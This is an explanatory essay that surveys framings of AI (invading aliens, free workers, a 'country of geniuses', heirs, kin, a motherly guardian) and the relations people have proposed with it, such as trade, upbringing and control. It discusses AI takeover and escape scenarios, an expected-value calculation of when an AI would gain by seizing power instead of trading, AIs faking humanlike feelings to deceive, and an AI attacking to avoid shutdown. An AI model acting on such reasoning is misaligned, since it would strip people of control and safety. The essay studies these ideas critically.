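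Most readers will side with the prisoners, who are people like them and whom the aliens could switch off at any moment. If that sympathy is justified, whoever runs such a computer owes something to the minds inside it. Yudkowsky mainly uses the sympathy to get readers to plan the escape. But he says in passing that one idealised method of reasoning, which would simulate every possible universe, would create endless conscious beings and "scarcely seems ethical".

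Yudkowsky's later aliens are mostly about values. In the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human crew meets one species that eats its own children and considers this the height of morality, and a more powerful species that finds all pain intolerable. The more powerful species wants to cure the other two, and would remove humans' capacity for suffering whether or not they agreed. Like Williamson's humanoids, these aliens are kind but impose their help. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, bird-like aliens consider the number of stones in a nest correct only if it is prime. The parable is meant to weaken the belief that any intelligent mind would come to want what we want. It does that well enough, but an author can give an invented species any values, so it isn't evidence of how likely AI systems are to end up with strange ones.

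### The alien who works for free

Mollick has described AI as a "somewhat weird alien who wants to work for free". This alien has no plans of its own, and the practical advice in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) suits that description. He advises readers to try AI on everything they do, tell it what kind of person to be, check its work, and assume that they will never again use an AI as bad as the current one. The word "weird" is a useful warning to new users that the system may write a good business plan and then make a mistake no human colleague would make, so it needs a different sort of supervision.

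The description's "wants" is less helpful, because a company trained the system to behave helpfully and can change its behavior next month. The company also charges for access, so "free" means cheap compared with a salary. A user who thinks of the system as an alien employee has no particular reason to ask who else employs it or who reads its messages.

Mollick's phrase also leaves out paid workers. Amodei describes AI as a general substitute for human labour, and has predicted that it will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Employers would benefit from a worker who needs no wages, but people applying for the same jobs would lose out. And if the alien really did want things, we would have to ask whether letting it work for nothing was fair, the same question raised by Petersen's contented launderers. Mollick offers the phrase as advice for users, and a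 chapter of his book is about aligning AI with human interests, but people repeat the phrase without mentioning the chapter.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei has used the image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe AI both as a worker and as a threat. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used it to sum up his definition of powerful AI. Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work by itself for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

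In that essay, Amodei imagines the geniuses working as biologists who design experiments and tell laboratory robots or human assistants to carry them out. He reasons about intelligence the way an economist reasons about labour, where hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. He then asks where more intelligence would help most. One of his answers is inventing new tools for biology, such as gene editing. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such inventions ten times as fast.

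*The Adolescence of Technology* treats the same country as a national security problem. Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a head of state when 50 million such geniuses materialise somewhere in the world in about 2027. The adviser should ask whether the country is hostile. If it just follows orders, like a nation of mercenaries, terrorists might hire some of the geniuses, or a dictator might control them all. Even a peaceful country could put everyone else out of work, or change the world too fast for anyone to cope. Amodei thinks a competent report would call this perhaps the most serious security threat in a century. Fortune (2026) remarked that he didn't say which threat from a century ago he was comparing it with.

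Amodei's image of a country of geniuses deals with power better than the alien fleet does, because it separates what the geniuses want from who gives them orders. It deals less well with where they come from, because a country that "materialises" has no builder. Amodei himself runs one of the companies trying to build it. He does list a rogue corporation among the possible owners, and elsewhere in the essay he worries about the wealth and influence of AI companies. Quartz, which counted twelve uses of "country of geniuses", read the essay as partly a positioning statement for Anthropic. That is a fair point about his interests, but it has no bearing on whether 50 million tireless experts would be dangerous.

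Other critics think the image of a "country of geniuses" understates how capable AI could become. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei implicitly assumes progress mostly stops once AI reaches the level of the geniuses. Writers at MIRI make a similar complaint about *Machines of Loving Grace*, and say they had been using this kind of image for more than fifteen years. *That Alien Message* supports their claim to have used it before Amodei, at least the idea of a whole civilisation thinking at high speed inside a computer. The MIRI writers use the image to argue that nobody should build such a thing yet.

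Amodei also uses aliens as survivors, rather than as workers or enemies. His 2026 essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask the aliens. She would ask how they managed to "survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself". In Amodei's analogy, humanity is the adolescent, AI is the danger, and the aliens are adults who came through it. Near the end, he imagines thousands of worlds facing the same test.

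Amodei calls the passage "inevitable", and because nobody can decline to be an adolescent, the metaphor makes his view that AI can't be stopped seem like a fact about growing up. The metaphor also assumes, as Yefremov did, that societies mature as they advance. The astronomer's question of how a society handles power it isn't ready for is still a good one, and we could ask it about nuclear weapons without mentioning aliens.

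### From landing to making

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has shifted from comparing AI to aliens that have landed to describing it as beings that we create. In 2023 he told The Spectator Australia (*'We may be history'*, 2023) that it was as if aliens had landed and we hadn't quite noticed "because they speak very good English". By July 2025 he was speaking under the title *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025) and comparing current systems to a cute tiger cub. In 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he told The Guardian that we are creating beings of another species.

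The newer version avoids the chief weakness of Hawking's and leads to different advice. If companies are making the aliens, they can be blamed for how the aliens turn out. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports Hinton as saying that the big companies concentrate on making these beings cleverer and more determined to reach their goals, and that we wouldn't want to share the planet with the result. He wants developers to train AI to behave well rather than to pursue its goals whatever the consequences. In IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he advises making such systems "really care about us", which no one would propose for aliens already on their way. The same article points out that nobody has a reliable method for making AI care about us.

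Hinton means "beings" more literally than most people who use the comparison. In the abstract for a talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he asks why the public isn't more frightened of AI, and disputes the idea that AI systems can't have experiences, emotions or genuine desires. A system with no inner life could still be dangerous, so rejecting his view of consciousness is not a reason to reject his warning. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed a different claim, Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, as a number without scientific research behind it. Hinton presents the estimate as a way of showing the scale of the risk.

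The historian Yuval Noah Harari reads the letters "AI" as "alien intelligence", meaning that it makes decisions and has ideas in ways unlike ours, not that it comes from space. Whether this is true of today's language models, which learn from human writing, is disputed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared AI systems to immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He argued that they may take jobs, change the culture and be loyal to someone else, as people fear human immigrants will. The comparison combines the worker and the invader in one figure, which perhaps explains why people move so easily between the two. But much of its force comes from a hostility towards actual immigrants that Harari doesn't share.

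### The same premise, opposite advice

All these writers expect a non-human intelligence that can outdo us at many mental tasks. Their advice depends on what else they assume.

| Version | What it adds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues | It will be superior, and we may not be able to control it | Start research on the risks now |
| Mollick | It is already here and wants to help | Give it work, and check the results |
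| Amodei, 2024 | There will be millions of it, doing what we ask | Put it on the problems where intelligence is scarce |
| Amodei, 2026 | Its loyalties are uncertain, and someone may own it | Treat it as a matter of national security |
| Hinton, 2026 | We are making it, so we can influence what it cares about | Train it to care about us |

A calculation shows why the shared premise settles so little. Suppose a health service is deciding whether to let an AI system run its hospitals' computers. Let *B* be the benefit if the system does as people ask, *L* the loss if it pursues aims of its own, and *p* the chance that it pursues its own aims. Using the system is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, that is, if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the benefit is £100 million and the loss is £9.9 billion, the service should go ahead only if it estimates that *p* is below 1%.

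If a much more intelligent system multiplied both the benefit and the loss by ten, the limit would still be 1%. Greater intelligence affects the decision only if it changes *p* or raises the loss faster than the benefit.

People who picture a free worker take *p* to be almost zero and think the loss would be some bad work that somebody has to redo. They think every month of delay wastes money and perhaps lives. People who picture an invasion think we would lose everything we have, so they consider hardly any value of *p* low enough. The two groups could agree completely about how clever the system is and not notice that they disagree about its goals and about whether anyone could stop it.

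The health service can partly find these things out. It can test how often the system goes beyond its instructions, and it can limit the loss by starting with one hospital, keeping separate backups and making sure staff can cut off access. People facing an invasion usually can't run such a trial, and an employer who thinks the help is free may not see the need for one.

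## What relations other than use and conflict have been proposed?

An employer with a free worker and a country awaiting invasion both ask only what a new mind will do for them or to them. Other writers have proposed that people trade with AI, bring it up, treat it as family or let it look after them. Carlsmith's *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays from 2024, goes furthest into what any such relation would involve. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can.)

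### More than a tool or a competitor

Carlsmith uses the second species argument when he has only two sentences to explain the danger of AI, though he calls it far from airtight. It bothers him that the argument leaves out so much, presenting a new kind of mind only as a possible threat when meeting one could also be a time for wonder and conversation. The words "tool" and "competitor" make people think about power and fear. He wants to add "fellow creature", which we can use before deciding whether an AI is conscious or has moral rights. He thinks "tool" looks wrong once we use the new term.

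Carlsmith's first example is the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*. Craig Foster, a burned-out filmmaker, dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa and keeps visiting an octopus. She watches him warily from her den until he moves his hand slightly towards her and she reaches out and touches it. Later she rides on his hand and sits on his chest while he strokes her. She lives for only about a year, and he sees most of her life. Carlsmith admires how softly Foster approaches a mind so unlike his own.

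Foster risked little by being gentle, because an octopus couldn't do him much harm. Carlsmith finds the same attitude towards much stronger visitors in an early scene of *Arrival*, where the scientists hold up a whiteboard with the word "human" and an alien writes something back. Nobody can read the reply or knows what the aliens want, but each side has shown that it is aware of the other. Carlsmith thinks that moment has some value even before the two sides exchange any information.

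Carlsmith remembers a similar feeling from first using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Most people were asking what it could do, but he wanted to know what it was. The usual answer is that such a system is "just" software or "just" statistics. Carlsmith suspects that "just" mostly expresses boredom, since people can talk that way about anything, including consciousness. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and people came to cite his case as a warning against seeing a person in a program. Carlsmith accepts the warning but adds that a chatbot can be unlike a human without being like a calculator, and that people who stop at "just" have replaced one familiar picture with another.

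The impression of having met something is a good reason to be curious, but it doesn't establish much about the system. Foster could check his impression of the octopus against what biologists know about her nervous system and needs. With GPT-3, the impression came from text that the model produced because people write that way.

### The man who trusted the bears

Carlsmith himself gives the main counterexample to gentleness, the story of Timothy Treadwell in Werner Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man*. Treadwell was an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. He petted the bears, talked to them and filmed them for hundreds of hours, and he refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said that Treadwell had behaved as if he were among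 "people wearing bear costumes". Herzog saw no kinship or mercy in the bears' filmed faces, only "a half-bored interest in food".

Carlsmith still thinks Treadwell was right to regard the bears as fellow creatures, since they can probably suffer whether or not they care about us. Treadwell's mistake was expecting them to return his regard. Carlsmith compares him to a woman he knew who took a long time to realise that a man didn't love her, because she saw her own feelings in his face. How much we respect a creature is separate from what we expect it to do, and only our expectations matter in deciding whether to put up a fence, so Treadwell could have stayed behind a fence and loved the bears just as much.

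In Carlsmith's view, Herzog makes the opposite mistake by treating the bears as blank, and people who worry about AI often do the same. They describe the paperclip maximiser as a voracious, empty machine, and readers imagine being killed by a factory. But a mind that wants to kill us may have experiences too. Enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers, and an army may still have to fight them. An AI could likewise be both an enemy and a being we owe something.

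Treadwell's mistake is easier to make with AI systems than with bears, because companies train AI systems to seem human, whereas nobody trained the grizzlies to seem friendly. Carlsmith therefore reverses the clean-up man's remark and says that the AIs will be the ones wearing costumes. Some may also have their own reasons to seem more human, or more capable of suffering, than they are. He recalls a film, recognisably *Ex Machina*, in which an AI with a woman's body makes a man fall in love with her, then leaves him to die behind thick glass without looking at him.

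Such systems will probably be funny and gracious, and may understand us better than our friends do. Carlsmith expects AIs to have plenty of the understanding that Herzog found lacking in the bears, so understanding will no longer be a sign of goodwill. What a system says about its feelings will also be hard to interpret, because if developers have trained it to claim or deny them, its answer is mainly evidence about the training.

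### How much of the future should we control?

Treadwell's death makes control look attractive, and most of the later essays ask how far people should take it. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith set out the reasoning that he thinks drives much of the worry about AI, especially in Yudkowsky's writing:

1. The universe is indifferent to us, so nothing guarantees that events will turn out well.
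2. Minds do not come to share values as they get cleverer. An AI that cared only about paperclips would reflect on what counts as a paperclip.
3. Most ways of arranging the world are worthless by any particular set of values, so a good future needs someone to steer it.
4. Values that look similar in ordinary life may lead to very different worlds once a powerful mind pursues each to its limit.
5. So the future will be good by my values only if someone who shares them is in control.

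Carlsmith calls the distrust in the first two steps "deep atheism", and finds some forms of it plausible. But the argument would work just as well between humans. If superintelligent versions of you and your mother each rebuilt the universe to suit themselves exactly, each might find the other's as worthless as a heap of paperclips. The argument gives every agent, human or artificial, a reason to take as much power as it can. Carlsmith notes that we are normally frightened by someone who wants to be dictator of the universe.

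In the sixth essay, Carlsmith looks for an alternative in the way liberal societies already handle differences in values. He imagines a group of people who first appeared in the 1960s. They are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding, but they like to spend their own money on making paperclips. He thinks their neighbours should leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector or someone who watches bad television all day. He then supposes that the group is also cleverer and harder-working than everyone else, and honestly earns its way to owning most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a large, secure backyard, and the group turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips.

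Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder or theft, and one that calls for a different response. People may use force, even deadly force, against someone who is breaking into their house to kill them, but not against a peaceful rival with odd hobbies, with whom they may still compete for unclaimed land. The fear of AI combines a fear of being killed or robbed with a fear that the future will be used for things we don't value, and our rules about self-defence apply only to the first.

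Carlsmith therefore argues that having different values isn't enough to exclude an AI from influence over a society we share with it. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely advanced AI, if we could trust it, should do what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Carlsmith asks why only humans should be consulted, if by then other minds with moral standing are living among us. Excluding those minds because their values differ from ours would be a reason to exclude many humans too. He doesn't extend this tolerance to an AI that wants to murder people or run a torture chamber in its backyard.

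The paperclip story depends on Carlsmith's stipulation that its peaceful people will stay peaceful once they dominate everyone else. He says he isn't predicting this of misaligned AIs. Nobody could be sure of it in practice, so a cautious neighbour would see the group's growing power as a danger in itself, much as Liu's hunters do. The two fears are easy to separate in a thought experiment, but someone who has to decide before the rival's intentions are clear may not be able to separate them.

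Shaping the values of future minds raises another problem. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that people who no longer believe in objective morality become tyrants when they shape the values of later generations. Carlsmith mostly disagrees. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who will care only about paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who will respect moral rules, hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But developers also retrain models that already exist, and that could be closer to brainwashing. In the lecture, Carlsmith says that we now do things to AIs that we would find totally unacceptable if done to humans, and that if AIs come to have moral standing, we will need to say openly what we are trading off and why.

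Two of the last essays in Carlsmith's series describe an attitude he calls "green", a label from the card game Magic: The Gathering, which he associates with environmentalism, tradition and humility. A green person can respect something without sharing its values or admiring its abilities, and can enjoy encountering things they don't control. *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series*, a reader's summary, cites his remark that cutting down an ancient tree for lumber still feels "pretty off" to him. The outline adds its own concern that people who expect conflict with AI may make it slightly more likely.

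In the final essay, Carlsmith cautions readers against concluding that control is bad or that everything natural is sacred. Smallpox was natural, and people were right to eradicate it. He also warns in the lecture against rejecting the claim that AI is dangerous merely because someone could use it to justify seizing power. He ends by asking for firmness and gentleness in whatever proportion each case needs, and admits that he leaves many of the hardest questions unanswered. The series gives an engineer no rule for deciding whether to retrain a model that objects to retraining. But Carlsmith does treat respect for an AI as compatible with precautions against it, so wanting to respect an AI is no reason to argue against precautions, or the reverse.

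### Why don't we trade with ants?

People who suggest that a powerful AI might trade with us are often told that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful things for us, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, looking for leaks inside walls, or leaving our kitchens. We can't get these services by force, which can only kill the ants and get us a little dirt.

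The price would also be reasonable. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and that $5 worth might tempt them away from foraging. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. A colony of meat ants takes about three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg bandicoot, or roughly 70 g a day, which Grace guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Both sides would benefit even from a deal in which the ants leave the house and we put honey in the garden. These deals fail because we can't explain to the ants what we want or that we would pay for it, and ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. AI systems can talk to us, so we won't have this communication problem with them.

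Grace concedes that ants can do things we can't, whereas AI may one day do everything that humans do. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. But she argues that this could happen long after AI becomes powerful, and that even someone with no skills can be paid to get out of the way.

Grace's argument refutes the slogan, but communication doesn't guarantee trade. European colonists could talk to the people whose land they took, and often signed treaties with them first. One of her examples also fits her argument poorly, because farmers have used ants to control pests since about the year 400 without negotiating with them.

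In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that, to keep humans safe, capable AI systems with goals of their own should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Without such rights, they think, humans and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The rights are meant to make promises between the two sides worth keeping.

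Trade could change this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side gets 2 if both hold back, an attacker gets 3 and its victim 0, and each gets 1 if both attack. Attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (3 rather than 2) and against a hostile one (1 rather than 0), so both attack and get 1. Now suppose trade is worth 1 a year to each side for ten years if nobody attacks. Mutual restraint is then worth 12 to each side, while a surprise attack is still worth 3. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible but not certain. It therefore helps to begin with small deals, which let each side learn that the other keeps its word. An AI that can't own anything or enforce a contract has little reason to start trading.

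Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. This is a partial answer to the objection that a much stronger party may just take what it wants. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or check 1,000 invoices in an hour, and a person can write one report or check 100 invoices. Checking 100 invoices takes the AI six minutes, in which it could have written ten reports. If it gives the person five reports in exchange for checking the invoices, it ends up five reports ahead, and the person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one.

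But comparative advantage shows only that trading can be better than leaving each other alone, so an AI might still gain more by taking what we have. Let *V* be what the AI expects to gain from future trade with us, *S* the value of the land and power stations it could seize, *w* the chance that it would succeed, and *C* what it would lose in the fight. The AI gains more by seizing them if *wS* − *C* is greater than *V*. If *S* is 100, *C* is 20 and *V* is 10, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 30%. If it becomes so capable that *C* falls to 2 and *V* to 1, it breaks even at a 3% chance. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed, and farmers kept far fewer of them.

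So trade protects people best while the two sides have fairly equal power. Carlsmith makes the same point about tolerance in general, saying that its practical benefits usually depend on comparable power. He thinks that condition may hold at crucial stages on the way to more advanced AI, and he would like AIs to have an incentive in advance to work with humans on a fair settlement. Contract rights could be part of that incentive, but they would have to be granted early, and someone would have to keep enforcing them after humans were no longer strong enough to do it alone.

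### Minds that someone has to raise

A contract suits a mind that arrives fully formed, but the digients in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) are software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn as small children do. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, gets a job training them for a company that sells them as pets. Many customers tire of raising their digients and switch them off, and the company closes. A few owners, including Ana, keep raising theirs for years.

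Then the virtual world the digients live in goes out of date, and their owners can't afford to move them to a newer one. A company offers to pay if it can sell copies of the digients as sexual partners, after training them to enjoy it. Another firm isn't interested in the digients because it wants a product that responds like a person but doesn't have to be treated like one. Ana thinks that is impossible, because the good sense that comes from twenty years in the world can't be acquired any faster.

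A parent has nearly all the power at first and is supposed to use it for the child's good, then give it up. Chiang shows how hard this is when the parent is also the owner. A digient called Marco wants to accept the sex company's offer, and his owner, Derek, has to decide whether Marco is mature enough to choose. Derek would be overruling someone he has raised to think for himself if he refused, but Marco's consent may merely reflect his inexperience.

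Language models are the best evidence against Ana's claim. They have learned a lot of common sense from text in months of training, and a company can copy the finished model as often as it likes. Developers now describe the character they hope a model will have, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, but nobody spends years raising one model. Chiang's commercial point is sounder. Even a company that carefully forms a model's character has a reason to retire it when a newer one sells better, and a parent isn't supposed to have that kind of reason to give up a child.

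### Should we be glad to be replaced by our heirs?

Parents also expect their children to outlive them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He thought they would inherit our culture rather than our genes, and later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we had nothing left to contribute. The metaphor assumes that machines will take over from us, and makes losing power sound like retirement, which people usually don't resent their children for.

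Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI treat these heirs as strangers, and he has written that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't too strong as names for the attitude. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, people who worry about AI fear future AIs far more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill us and to fill the future with things of no value. Hanson denies both. He expects developers to design AIs to fit into human jobs, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people. He also thinks future humans will differ from us more than we like to think, because values have always changed, mostly for reasons other than good arguments. He concludes that the extra fear of AI is only favouritism towards our own kind.

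Carlsmith thinks the first half of this argument moves too fast. A system can fit into an office without sharing the values of the people in it, and the law may not restrain AIs that hold most of the hard power. Fear of someone different is also not always prejudice. If Bob likes murder and is about to become powerful, people with babies are right to worry about him.

The second half of Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss. He points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs. But anyone is likely to be glad of whatever process produced them, and Carlsmith notes that this would be true even of beings who wanted to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad of the change after thinking it over. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, its abolition was progress by his own standards. Hanson can't easily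 use that answer, because he denies that reasoning caused most of the change. He seems to be asking us to accept a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion, but he admits that planning the values of future people makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks Hanson is right that planning the values of AIs should make us uncomfortable too.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's case, that AIs may be no more likely to unite against humans than clever people are to unite against everyone else. This would help us most if the AIs needed secure property to deal with one another and kept ours secure too. Another reader thought we might fare much the same either way unless many of the AIs were reliably on our side.

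The word "children" also suggests a gradual handover, because human generations overlap and children usually take over slowly from parents who chose to have them. If AI progresses quickly, it could take over from people in mid-career who never agreed to create it and whose own children were expecting to inherit.

### A mother who can't be overruled

Hinton reverses the family roles, making AI the mother and humans the baby. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that plans to keep AI submissive would fail because systems much cleverer than us would find ways around our controls. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. A baby can't force its mother to do anything, but she responds to its crying because she cares about it. He therefore wants developers to build something like a maternal instinct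 into AI.

Hinton's proposal gives up control in the ordinary sense and relies entirely on the AI's goals. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic, but wanted engineers to build in both empathy and submission to humans. His version restores much of the control that Hinton thinks we will lose.

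The comparison to mothers does not fully support Hinton's proposal. A mother's care comes from a long evolutionary history, and developers have no reliable substitute for it. Human mothers' care also depends on their circumstances. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented how often mothers without enough food or help have abandoned their infants. A good mother also wants her child to grow up and stop needing her, while the humans in Hinton's proposal would presumably remain dependent. If the AI's idea of our good were slightly wrong, we would be in the position of Williamson's townspeople, with a devoted guardian and no way to correct it. Hinton could fairly answer that if control is going to fail, a guardian that cares about us is much better than one that doesn't.

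### Machines as relatives

*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, begins from Indigenous traditions in which people already have relatives who aren't human. The four writers draw on different traditions and don't claim to speak for all Indigenous people. The Hawaiian part plays on *ʻāina*, the word for land, and suggests treating AI as we should treat whatever feeds and supports us. The Cree part is about where AI belongs in a circle of kinship that extends well beyond humans, and whether people could include it without making it a slave. In Lakota thought, stones can have an inner life. Computers consist largely of minerals, so the Lakota part argues that treating AI well begins with how people mine its materials.

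In this view, people and machines have obligations to each other, and neither is the master. Bryson wants designers to ensure that we owe our machines nothing, but these writers think people have obligations from the beginning to what they make. The essay also includes miners, rivers and landfill, which most other framings of AI ignore.

Kinship requires someone to meet the obligations on the other side. A chatbot's maker can change its behaviour overnight, and would probably be delighted if customers thought of the product as family. The essay partly addresses this by considering materials, since a company that poisons a river to build a machine has already broken its obligations. But a community that recognises a river or a stone as a relative has ceremonies and elders to teach what that requires. Someone who borrows only the word "kin" lacks that guidance, as did Treadwell, who thought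 of the bears as something like kin.

### Which proposals need the AI to have experiences?

Some of these proposals would lose their point if AI systems turned out to feel nothing, and others would hardly change.

| Proposal | What the AI must have | If it has no experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Goals, and the ability to keep agreements | Nothing changes |
| A motherly AI | A dependable tendency to protect us | Nothing changes, if "care" means behaviour |
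| Kinship | A place in a web of obligations | Depends on the tradition, since some include land and stones |
| Gentleness | Perhaps only preferences and sophisticated thought | Weaker, but some reasons for respect remain |
| Upbringing | Interests that neglect can harm | A reason to train it well remains, but no duty to keep it running |
| Descendants | A life worth handing the future to | Most of the appeal goes |

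Carlsmith is unusually willing to respect AIs that may not be sentient. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness will survive close study, and imagines aliens who care about a slightly different property and deny that humans have it. We would hardly accept this as a reason to take away our rights. But if sentience isn't the test, he needs another way to explain why a person may own a laptop but not a slave. He suggests that the difference may depend on how much of an agent the system is and whether it would have made a good partner for cooperation, though he admits that this is hand-waving. Salib and Goldstein can avoid the problem, because a company can sign a contract without being conscious.

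Moravec's proposal is the most vulnerable to the possibility that AIs feel nothing. If people let AI heirs that feel nothing replace them, nobody will be left to enjoy the inheritance, whereas people who trade with such an AI still receive the goods.

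## Do these framings misdescribe intelligence and present AI systems?

Nearly every framing so far has treated AI as somebody people can trade with, raise or go to war with. Some critics think this is the basic mistake. Others accept that future systems may act for themselves, but object to what the stories assume about cleverness, ambition or evidence.

### Can a story be evidence?

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that whenever he brought up advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, but they reasoned from them as though the events had happened on another planet and might happen here too. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, passes on a summary that describes the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements someone invented and selected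 to write fiction.

A forecaster can say that she doesn't know or spread her confidence over several outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details, each of which makes the whole story less likely. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of gaining control of weapons and, if it does, a 50% chance of attacking at once. Suppose people then have a 20% chance of surviving long enough to fight back and, if they do, a 10% chance of winning. The plot of a typical robot war film would then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like the film has skipped the harder job of choosing which possibilities to consider. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly dying out with no heroes to resist, because that wouldn't be much fun to watch.

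Yudkowsky writes parables himself, and some readers think he breaks his own rule. In a dialogue from 2025, two robots travelling to a planet argue about the fleshy creatures who live there. One is confident that the creatures will be obedient, and the other keeps listing strange things they might do instead. The planet is Earth, so the strange things turn out to be true. One reader called this cheating, because Yudkowsky had arranged for one robot's wild guesses to be right. Another replied that the doubting robot claims only that nobody can rule its examples out, and that examples taken from Earth are at least known to be possible.

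The second reader is right about that limited claim. An invented case can refute the claim that something *must* be so, provided the case is possible, but it can't show how often such things happen. *That Alien Message* works as a reply to people who think a slow channel is bound to hold a fast thinker. The prisoners' escape succeeds because Yudkowsky wrote it that way, so it isn't evidence that a real one would.

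### Is there one scale of intelligence?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and calculators have long been better than us at arithmetic. Kelly expects many kinds of artificial mind, each with its own mixture of strengths. In 2015 he had proposed calling such minds "artificial aliens", because he thought their value would lie in thinking differently from us.

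In a 2017 history of the idea of intelligence, Cave asks why people expect the most intelligent to be in charge. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and Aristotle thought that some people were natural slaves because they couldn't reason fully. European colonisers later said much the same of the people they conquered. When Cave was a child in England, a test at the age of eleven decided which children would be prepared for the professions and which for manual work. People who have learned to believe that intelligence gives someone the right to rule will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to claim that right.

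The usual reply is that a system needs broad competence to be dangerous, and that this competence needn't fit on a single scale. Nobody can rank armies by one number either, but one army can still conquer another. If taking control of a computer network depends on finding flaws, writing programs, persuading staff and working all night, then a system that is good enough at all four is dangerous even if it lacks unrelated abilities.

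Kelly's point counts against the image of a "superior civilisation", which suggests that the newcomers will beat us at everything. An uneven mind has weaknesses that people can look for and exploit. Cave's history explains why the step from "cleverer" to "in charge" seems obvious to so many people, and why anyone making the second-species argument needs to defend it, but it doesn't show that the step is wrong. It also suggests a different danger, that people who think the cleverest should rule may hand decisions to a machine simply because it scores well.

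Schmer-Galunder objects to a related assumption, that being rational means making the best choices for some measurable goal. Her example is a Balinese cockfight that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described. Men stake a large part of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that is plainly going to lose. They are betting to support their allies and save face, but an observer who thinks they want money will call them irrational.

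This is a persuasive criticism of how AI researchers describe people. But the assumption it criticizes is close to a literal description of post-training, which rewards a model for high scores. A machine trained this way might resemble the economists' rational man more than a Balinese gambler does.

### Does a clever machine want power?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. He found it telling that so few people predicting AI's future imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate anyone.

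LeCun made a similar case in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence and ambition go together in humans because we evolved as social animals that compete for rank, and that machines have no such history. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are intelligent and mostly solitary, and show no interest in dominating others.

Bostrom agrees with Pinker and LeCun that intelligence and goals are separate, which is why he could imagine a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. He disagrees with them about whether a machine with an innocent goal will seek power. Even in the second *Terminator* film, the AI attacks because its operators panic and try to switch it off, not out of hatred or pride.

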